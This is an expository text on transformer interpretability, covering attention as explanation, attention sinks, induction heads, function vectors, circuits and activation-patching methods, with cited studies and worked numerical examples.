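Before this framework existed, researchers disagreed about whether an attention pattern shows why a model made its prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with a single attention layer on classification and question answering. If the attention weights explained the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. On one negative film review, the network attended to "waste", but moving the attention to other words, mainly "was", left the prediction unchanged at 0.01. The average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets in the recurrent networks, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 in simpler networks that processed each word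 separately before attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from altered weights. The network had learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing them by hand for each example didn't produce another model that would attend that way. They also argued that a weighting can be one explanation without being the only possible one. Some of the tasks barely needed attention. On a news-classification dataset, networks scored 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones. They then used the recurrent network's attention weights to guide a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. On diabetes records, this model scored 0.753, compared with 0.404 using uniform weights and 0.503 using weights trained to differ from the original, so the learned weights carried information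 about which words matter. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are incorrect.

The split into two circuits settles part of this. With $d$ as the direction of the logit difference, the direct contribution of token $j$ through one head is, normalisation aside,

$$A_{ij}\;\times\; d \cdot (W_O W_V\, x_j)$$

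The attention weight is only the first factor, so a token that gets less attention can contribute more. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to one token and 0.2 to "Paris", and the second factor is 0.1 for the first token and 6 for "Paris". The first token then contributes 0.08 and "Paris" contributes 1.2. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone, but length doesn't show whether the vector raises or lowers the right answer's score. Different attention patterns can also give the same prediction, because moving attention between two tokens changes little if the OV circuit maps them to similar vectors.

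But $x_j$ is the vector at a position, not the word itself. In a recurrent network, and in every transformer layer after the first attention layer, the vector at "was" can already contain information from "waste". This is probably why the correlations were higher when the network processed words separately. Like all direct attribution, the formula also leaves out effects that pass through later layers. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how the field moved from displaying attention patterns to intervening on heads to establish causes.

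### Attention sinks

The most common case of a large weight with little effect is the attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. It is usually the first token, often a marker for the beginning of the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the name after finding that models failed when a program saved memory by discarding the keys and values of the earliest tokens. Putting a few of them back restored performance. Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received 46.7% of all attention in a 15-billion-parameter model, and 83% in one layer, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

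Attention sinks arise because a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head cannot attend to nothing. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream. Sinks appeared even in a 14-million-parameter model and on random tokens. No sinks formed when they trained models of up to a billion parameters with an attention function whose weights need not sum to one.

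*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the first token otherwise. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token has the smallest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a single softmax layer needs a sink for a task of this kind. The task is to output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If the layer spread attention over ordinary tokens at the other positions, its OV circuit would have to map those tokens to nearly zero to keep the output at zero, and the layer could not then output their average at the trigger. As the error shrinks, attention to the first token must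 therefore approach 1 at every position except the trigger. With several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. Attention that uses $\max(0, z)$ in place of the softmax can solve the task without a sink.

Barbero and colleagues explain sinks more broadly, arguing that repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too alike and that inactive heads slow this down. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the first-token marker. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts formed many. Barbero and colleagues also expected larger models to have more sinks. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% at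 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. The evidence on size is weaker than the evidence on text length, because Gu and colleagues saw sinks grow with size in only one of the five model families they compared.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how GPT-2 small builds its sink. GPT-2 adds a learned constant $b_Q$ to each query, which adds $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$ to the score. This term depends only on the token being looked at, so it changes that token's score by the same amount for every later token. The first MLP layer gives the first position's vector very large values in the few coordinates that most affect this term. The table shows the average attention to the first position in layers 4 to 11, from tokens in the second half of 40-token texts.

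| Change to the model | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Set $b_Q$ to zero | 25% |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 2% |
| Zero the key weights for the three main coordinates | 37% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56% |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 56% |

GPT-2's sink thus depends on position, not on which token comes first. Sinks in other models must form differently, since many of those models have no query constant or no position vectors. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that when the input was one token repeated, 62% of heads in the largest GPT-2 still had a sink, but sinks disappeared in the Llama models, where all positions then hold the same vector.

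Some newer designs give heads another way to stay inactive. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS adds a learned number $b$ to the softmax, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026):

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when the developers tried this method, the first token remained the main sink in several heads. They left the method out of their final design. Gated attention instead multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. In Qiu and colleagues' model, gating cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The attention pattern in such a model no longer shows whether a head is inactive, so one has to check the gate as well.

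### Does a head have one job?

If each head had one simple job, a short program should be able to predict its attention pattern from the text. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried this on all 1,664 heads of four models, including GPT-2 small and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. They recorded each head's patterns on simple stories and had a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, write a Python function that takes a sentence and returns an attention pattern $\hat{A}$. They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern:

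$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

After one round of revision, the researchers gave each head the best-scoring program from the whole collection. For GPT-2 small, the paper reports a mean overlap of 69% in its main text but 61% in its appendix. The best program for 96% of this model's heads had been written for a different head, so many of the programs describe generic patterns rather than what a particular head does.

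Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs in place of the real attention patterns, starting with the best matches. They left the OV circuits unchanged, so the programs determined which tokens a head attended to but not what it copied from them. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Replacing up to 30–40% did not significantly reduce scores on six question-answering benchmarks. The patterns do matter, since programs of the wrong type raised perplexity more than tenfold within the first 5–10% of heads replaced.

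However, many of the easiest heads to replace attend mostly to the first token, and deleting these heads also did little harm. Replacing heads gave nearly the same benchmark results as deleting them until about half the heads in GPT-2 small, or a third of those in the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, had been replaced or deleted. Perplexity provides better evidence for the programs. Replacing heads with programs gave lower perplexity than deleting them at every level tested in GPT-2 small and the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Short programs do not yet account for the substantial fraction of heads that had an overlap below 60%.

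Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, looked at a few heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 in much more detail. HeadVis is an interactive Anthropic tool that shows a head's attention across a wide range of text and breaks down its scores and outputs by feature. They conclude that a head's behaviour across all text rarely matches what its behaviour on a narrow task suggests. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public version of the tool covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

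Earlier work on line breaks had already described one of these heads, which helps calculate the width of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. In other text, it also attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", which the tokenizer splits in two, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. Even in this clear case, the attention patterns and the breakdown by feature had not shown that the head attends strongly within years only for years from 1000 to 1986.

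Because a head's output has many dimensions, the head can write the results of unrelated tasks in different directions, which later layers can distinguish. An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so its output alone cannot show which of several causes activated it.

Earlier work had found another head selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were such questions. Its OV circuit always copies what is stored at the attended token. Its QK circuit seems to match content the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to produce it, whether the text is a quiz, a dialogue or a sentiment label. The features for these cases are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general job, and that answering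 multiple-choice questions is one case of it, but they have no description precise enough to test against every example. A third head is a looser variant of the induction heads that copy repeated text. In this head, the second token of "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream", apparently because the words rhyme.

Attention patterns alone revealed little about the last head, which mostly attends between places and people. In one list, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country listed. Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The QK circuit produces this effect. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat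 similar directions (mean cosine 0.17), but the country's query points away from its cities' keys (−0.47) and is nearly perpendicular to the keys of other cities (0.01).

In ordinary text the rule was much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight to 0.08, while replacing it with the other African countries gave a median of 0.27. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambia-related features at "a", which the later head was responding to.

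## How attention heads combine, and induction heads

An attention head can read what heads in earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this "composition". Since a head reads the stream through its queries, keys and values, there are three kinds of composition.

### Composition through queries, keys and values

Let head 1 be in an earlier layer than head 2, and write $W_{QK}$ for a head's QK circuit and $W_{OV}$ for its OV circuit. At position $j$, head 1 adds $\sum_k A^1_{jk} W^1_{OV}\,x_k$ to the stream. Head 2 computes its key at $j$ partly from this, so its score for attending from $i$ to $j$ contains, up to the usual scaling, the term

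$$x_i^{\top}\, W^2_{QK}\, W^1_{OV} \sum_k A^1_{jk}\, x_k$$

This is K-composition, which lets head 2 attend to a token because of something elsewhere in the text, such as the word before it. In Q-composition, head 1 writes at position $i$ and changes head 2's query there. Both change which tokens head 2 attends to.

V-composition instead changes what head 2 copies. The part of its output that comes from head 1 is

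$$\sum_j A^2_{ij} W^2_{OV} \Big(\sum_k A^1_{jk} W^1_{OV}\, x_k\Big) = \sum_k (A^2 A^1)_{ik}\; W^2_{OV} W^1_{OV}\; x_k$$

The right-hand side has the form of a single head with the attention pattern $A^2A^1$ and the OV circuit $W^2_{OV}W^1_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Composition through queries or keys doesn't reduce to a single head in this way, because head 1's output then passes through head 2's softmax.

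GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair is a potential virtual head. To test whether these matter, Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention patterns of a two-layer model without MLP layers, then reran it with the patterns fixed and all paths through two heads blocked. The loss changed little. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

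### Measuring composition from the weights

Elhage and colleagues measured K-composition by the size of the matrix product that connects the two heads:

$$\frac{\lVert W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^2_{QK} \rVert_F\, \lVert W^1_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Q-composition score replaces $W^2_{QK}$ with its transpose, and the V-composition score replaces it with $W^2_{OV}$. They then subtracted the score expected for random matrices.

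The original 2021 figure for the two-layer model showed only K-composition between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. According to a later correction note, the software had reordered the matrices in the product, which changes this norm but not the eigenvalues. The corrected figure keeps the original connections and adds more. Most notably, two of the second-layer heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

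Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few directions with large weights can dominate the composition score. Their alternative ignores the size of the weights and compares only the subspace that head 1 writes to with the subspace that head 2's queries, keys or values read from:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

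The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces, which have 64 dimensions each in GPT-2 small. The projection kernel is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 64 if they coincide. For two random subspaces, it is about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$.

Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by each measure and checked how well the top pairs picked out 36 heads with known roles, mostly from one well-studied circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265, but three other similarity measures did better than both for connections through values. The projection kernel also gave low scores to some connections that earlier experiments had established. The largest model tested had under a billion parameters. Like the composition score, the projection kernel shows which heads could pass information to each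 other, but researchers still have to run the model to see whether they do.

### Building an induction head

The second-layer heads in Elhage and colleagues' model were induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, if each word in "When Mary Grant arrived, Mary" is one token, an induction head at the second "Mary" copies "Grant".

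| Token | What the previous-token head writes there | Does this match the current token, "Mary"? |
|---|---|---|
| When | nothing useful | no |
| Mary | When | no |
| Grant | Mary | yes |
| arrived | Grant | no |
| , | arrived | no |

The circuit works in three steps:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it. Its OV circuit writes that token's identity into a separate subspace, so the vector at "Grant" now also contains "Mary".
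2. At the second "Mary", the induction head computes its query from the current token. It computes its keys from the subspace in which the previous-token head wrote. The query therefore matches the key at "Grant", and the head attends there.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the attended token, which raises the logit of "Grant".

The match in step 2 is K-composition. Without it, the head could compare "Mary" only with the tokens themselves, and would attend to the earlier "Mary" instead of the word after it. If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

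Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the weights. If the account is right, the matrix that compares the current token with each earlier token's predecessor should favour identical tokens, and the OV circuit should favour copying. Both matrices had almost entirely positive eigenvalues in every induction head of the two-layer model.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second method in GPT-2, which relies on Q-composition. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and copies its position vector. The induction head's query then shifts this position forward by one. This method requires position vectors in the residual stream, so models with rotary encoding cannot use it.

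### The test on repeated random tokens

An induction head follows the same rule whatever the tokens are, so it should work on meaningless text. In the standard test, a program draws $s$ tokens at random and then repeats them. Nothing about ordinary language helps with the second half, but copying predicts it perfectly. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed the first copy:

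$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\; i+1}$$

The induction heads in the two-layer model passed this test. Olsson and colleagues then used the test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends in this way and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Larger models have many such heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 heads with a score above 0.3 in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters. Models of the same size with a purpose-built copying head had only 4 but copied better.

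A model doesn't necessarily depend on a head that has a high score. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that disabling the five highest-scoring heads in each of several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement that repetition normally brings. The smallest loss was in GPT-2 large, where other heads evidently took over.

### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can do this task only if the product $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to the text length $n$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ is the number of entries in each vector and $p$ is the number of bits per entry. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay fixed as $n$ grows, and $p$ need only grow with the logarithm of $n$.

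The proof uses a text of $k$ pairs, each a marker followed by a bit, with a question mark at the end. One marker is also a question mark, and the right output is the bit after it. Alice knows all the bits, and Bob knows which one is marked. If Alice may send Bob only one message, it must contain at least $k$ bits, because she doesn't know which one he needs.

A small one-layer transformer would let Alice send less. Each head averages over tokens, so she could add up the terms for her own tokens and send the totals, which take roughly $hmp$ bits. Bob could then add his terms and compute the output. The output would give him the right bit, so $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$. With two layers, Alice can't compute her totals, because the vector at each bit also depends on the marker before it, which she doesn't know.

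The theorem describes a growth rate and gives no useful limit for a particular model. With 16-bit numbers, a single layer with GPT-2 small's dimensions would have an $hmp$ of about 147,000, far above GPT-2 small's 1,024 positions. The practical evidence is that Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in ordinary one-layer models.

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, show that a single attention-only layer needs at least $k+1$ heads for tasks that chain $k+1$ lookups, where each lookup starts from the token the previous one found. This holds even if the layer has unlimited vector dimension and precision.

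### The case that induction heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size, and examined 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The table gives their ratings of the evidence for this claim.

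| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the keys shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads | strong, causal | medium, causal | not tested |
| Heads that match abstract patterns | – | – | plausibility |
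| Mechanism read from the weights | weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Similarity of small and large models | – | – | analogy |

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. (A difference of 0.4 means that the right token gets about 1.5 times the probability.) Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. But something else could have caused both the induction heads and the rise in in-context learning. For example, models may learn to compose heads in general at this point, which would enable other mechanisms too. For large models, the researchers also had only about 15 snapshots of training.

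*Changed keys.* To intervene, Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is learned in training, and $\sigma(\alpha)$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous token's key is mixed into the current one. This mixing makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than they had without it. Induction heads therefore seem to be the simplest mechanism for the improvement in in-context learning, though large models may add other mechanisms.

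Disabling induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. In models with MLP layers, the result is harder to interpret because some of the learning may come from attention and MLP layers working together. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their large models, so the causal evidence covers only models with up to six layers.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that passed the random-token test also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the matching word in a translation. Another found earlier lines of the same type, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. These examples show that induction heads can match abstract patterns, but not how often they do. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, later found a partly separate set of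 heads that copy whole words by meaning and are responsible for word-level translation. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

The other two lines of evidence are inferences. One is that a head that copies whatever followed the current token last time must help with repeated text, and the other is that small and large models look alike on every measure taken. Neither shows how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from induction heads.

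### Function vectors

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt. Certain heads produce outputs that represent the task, and the sum of these outputs is called a function vector. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) notes that adding a function vector for antonyms to the residual stream can make a model give antonyms without any examples in the prompt.

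Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found these heads with an earlier method by Todd and colleagues. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that it no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts. They scored the head by how much this replacement raised the probability of the right answer.

In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt compared the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores to the 2% with the highest function-vector scores. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and 5–15% of their heads in the other five. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove some function-vector heads, so when they removed one kind, they kept any head that was in the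 top 2% for the other.

In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap widened as models grew. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, although by a smaller margin as models grew. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as in-context learning.

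Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, but no head changed in the other direction. They speculated that learning induction helps models develop function vectors.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) tested this kind of dependence by changing how a model was trained. They trained a billion-parameter model but left out the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict, which were 31.7% of the total. Its accuracy on repeated random tokens ended 66% below that of a normally trained model. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, at least over the first 5,000 steps.

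On 34 tasks where the model had to produce the answer itself, the altered model scored 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues excluded prompts that happened to contain the right answer in another example, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model and still mattered. This is good evidence that few-shot learning doesn't need the sudden appearance of strong induction heads. But the altered model kept some weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show that function vectors could form without any.

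Stopping a model from copying isn't enough to make it use a better strategy. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that define word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", show three of the four combinations on invented words, and ask for the fourth. The correct answer under the rule is "wug-or-nak", but copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer and eight the correct one. In a 360-million-parameter model, Yang and colleagues trained ten copying heads to stop attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form.

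### Several mechanisms in one small model

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced how the same small network can learn from context in different ways. They trained two-layer transformers with MLP layers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities.

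The models used four strategies, each with its own circuit. The simplest was to predict each state according to how often it had appeared in the sequence. The first attention layer averaged over the sequence, and an MLP layer turned the average into a prediction. A better strategy used an induction head that averaged over all earlier matches. If state A had led to B twice and to C once, the model gave B a probability of about two thirds. Neither strategy required the model to have seen the chain before.

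The other two strategies identify which training chain produced the sequence and retrieve its table from the weights. One recognises the chain from how often each state occurs, and the other mainly from pairs of neighbouring states. In the circuit that uses pairs, the first layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes into one vector, and the last MLP layer combines this vector with the current state to make a prediction. The vector works much like a function vector: when Gibson and colleagues moved it from a sequence produced by one chain into a sequence produced by another, the model predicted according to the first chain's table.

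With fewer than about 94 chains, the models memorised them, while with more, induction heads formed abruptly. This threshold depends on how quickly the models learn one strategy relative to the other, and it roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the learning of the induction circuit.

Induction heads form abruptly because attending to the previous state and matching on it are each nearly useless without the other. At first, only weak statistical biases strengthen both. Once both are strong enough, the loss falls steeply. The theory predicts that longer sequences delay this point, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that induction heads form more slowly with longer contexts.

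Even above 94 chains, models could gradually replace the induction head with memorised tables if training continued long enough, and this took longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that beyond about 7,000 chains, a network of this size cannot store the tables and keeps its induction head permanently.

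## What a circuit is and how a component is shown to be responsible

A previous-token head and the induction head that reads from it form a small circuit. The term comes from work on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. A feature is a neuron or a combination of neurons in one layer.

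Olah and colleagues describe a circuit that detects curves. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects a simple curve detector in an early layer to a more selective one in a later layer. The positive weights in this grid lie along a curve, so the later neuron responds to a matching piece of curve at each point. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights there. A larger circuit handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. Olah and colleagues could work out these algorithms by examining the weights. When they set all the weights of the curve detectors by hand, the new detectors behaved much like the originals.

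Reading weights reveals less in a transformer, because the information an attention head moves between tokens depends on the attention pattern, which changes with the text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) therefore started from a behaviour. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and they looked for the attention heads responsible by changing activations and observing the output. Their circuits are coarser than those in InceptionV1, because the parts are whole heads instead of features.

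### The definition

Let $M$ be the graph of the whole model and $C$ a subgraph. To run $C$, one runs the model but replaces the output of everything outside $C$ with a value that carries no information about the task. The performance of $C$ is

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\big[\,m(C(x))\,\big]$$

where $D$ is a set of inputs and $m$ measures the behaviour. $C$ is a candidate circuit if it is small and $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. Wang and colleagues took $D$ to be sentences from 15 templates and $m$ to be the logit difference between the two names, which averages 3.56 in the full model. Their circuit is a claim about those sentences and that measure. It doesn't cover everything GPT-2 small does with names.

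Elhage and colleagues' QK and OV circuits describe what a single head can do on any input, while a circuit for a behaviour identifies the heads that matter on particular texts.

A component can also contain information that the model never uses. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a toy network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

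$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

A probe could read $x$ perfectly from $h_1$, but changing $h_1$ has no effect on the output. Only $h_3$ passes the input on.

Some researchers also require the subgraph to work by itself. Chen and colleagues call such a subgraph a sheaf. It must contribute causally to the behaviour and still perform the task when everything outside it outputs zero. An ordinary circuit is tested with the outputs of the rest of the model replaced by averages or by activations from other prompts, which can still supply general information, such as that the next word should be a name. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced the stricter requirement in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* after finding that circuits based on activation patching often failed alone, and that the rest of the model still did the task adequately without them.

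### Removing a component

The simplest test of a component is to remove it and see whether the behaviour suffers. Removal means replacing its output, and the replacement matters. Suppose that a head writes 9 in some direction when the answer is one name and 11 when it is another. (The numbers are invented.)

- Zero ablation writes 0. This removes the difference between the names, but also a constant of about 10 that later layers may rely on.
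- Mean ablation writes the average, 10. The constant stays and the information about the name disappears.
- Resample ablation writes the value from another input, such as 11 in place of 9.

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they replaced each component's output with its mean instead. They also had to choose which inputs to average over. One name always appears twice in their task, so an average over task sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each template, which removed that information but kept the grammar.

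In the invented example, the head never writes 10. Chan and colleagues object that replacing activations with zeros or means takes the model too far from activations it can really have. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this argument in favour of resampling.

Removing parts of a network usually does some harm, whatever the parts do. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each circuit with a random set that has the same number of heads and MLP layers. With $\text{acc}$ as the accuracy after removing a set, they define

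$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing})}$$

If accuracy is 0.9 in the intact model, 0.8 after removing a random set of components and 0.2 after removing the circuit, necessity is about 0.67. A high necessity score doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. In the models tested, removing the heads and MLP layers of another task's circuit often hurt performance about as much.

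### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. Take "Paris is the capital of" as the clean prompt and "Berlin is the capital of" as the corrupted one, and measure the logit of "France" minus that of "Germany". Suppose that this difference is 2.5 on the clean prompt and −1.5 on the corrupted one, and that the question is what a particular head contributes. (These numbers are invented too.)

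In denoising, one runs the corrupted prompt but gives the head its activation from the clean run. If the logit difference rises from −1.5 to 1.7, the normalised effect is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.7 + 1.5}{2.5 + 1.5} = 0.8$$

In noising, which is resample ablation with a chosen prompt, one runs the clean prompt and gives the head its activation from the corrupted run. If the difference falls from 2.5 to 1.3, the normalised effect is

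$$\frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2.5 - 1.3}{2.5 + 1.5} = 0.3$$

In both cases, 0 means the patch has no effect and 1 means it fully switches the model from one behaviour to the other. A head that works against the right answer gets a negative value. Here the head can restore most of the behaviour, but removing it weakens the behaviour only a little.

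Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the choice of corrupted prompt determines which components the test can detect. For "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates those that represent the language. Patching misses components that treat both prompts alike. With one prompt about Angela Merkel and another about Joe Biden, for example, it would miss any component that only establishes that the answer is a country.

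A component's apparent importance also depends on how the output is measured. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so probabilities exaggerate the effect of any component that pushes the model past a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but a patch that damages the model can lower the logit of the wrong answer and look like a partial recovery. They advise checking the two logits separately. Since patching takes a separate run for each component, researchers working with large models often use faster approximations.

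### Two heads, opposite verdicts

The gap between 0.8 and 0.3 has a logical explanation, which is easiest to see with two heads and a behaviour that is either right or wrong. The behaviour could need only one of the heads, A or B (an OR gate), or it could need both (an AND gate). A head is "clean" when it has its activation from the clean prompt.

| Head A | Head B | Either suffices | Both necessary |
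|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | right | right |
| clean | corrupted | right | wrong |
| corrupted | clean | right | wrong |
| corrupted | corrupted | wrong | wrong |

Noising head A starts from the top row and corrupts A. Denoising it starts from the bottom row and restores A.

| Test of head A | Either suffices | Both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | still right, so A looks irrelevant | now wrong, so A looks responsible |
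| Denoising | now right, so A looks responsible | still wrong, so A looks irrelevant |

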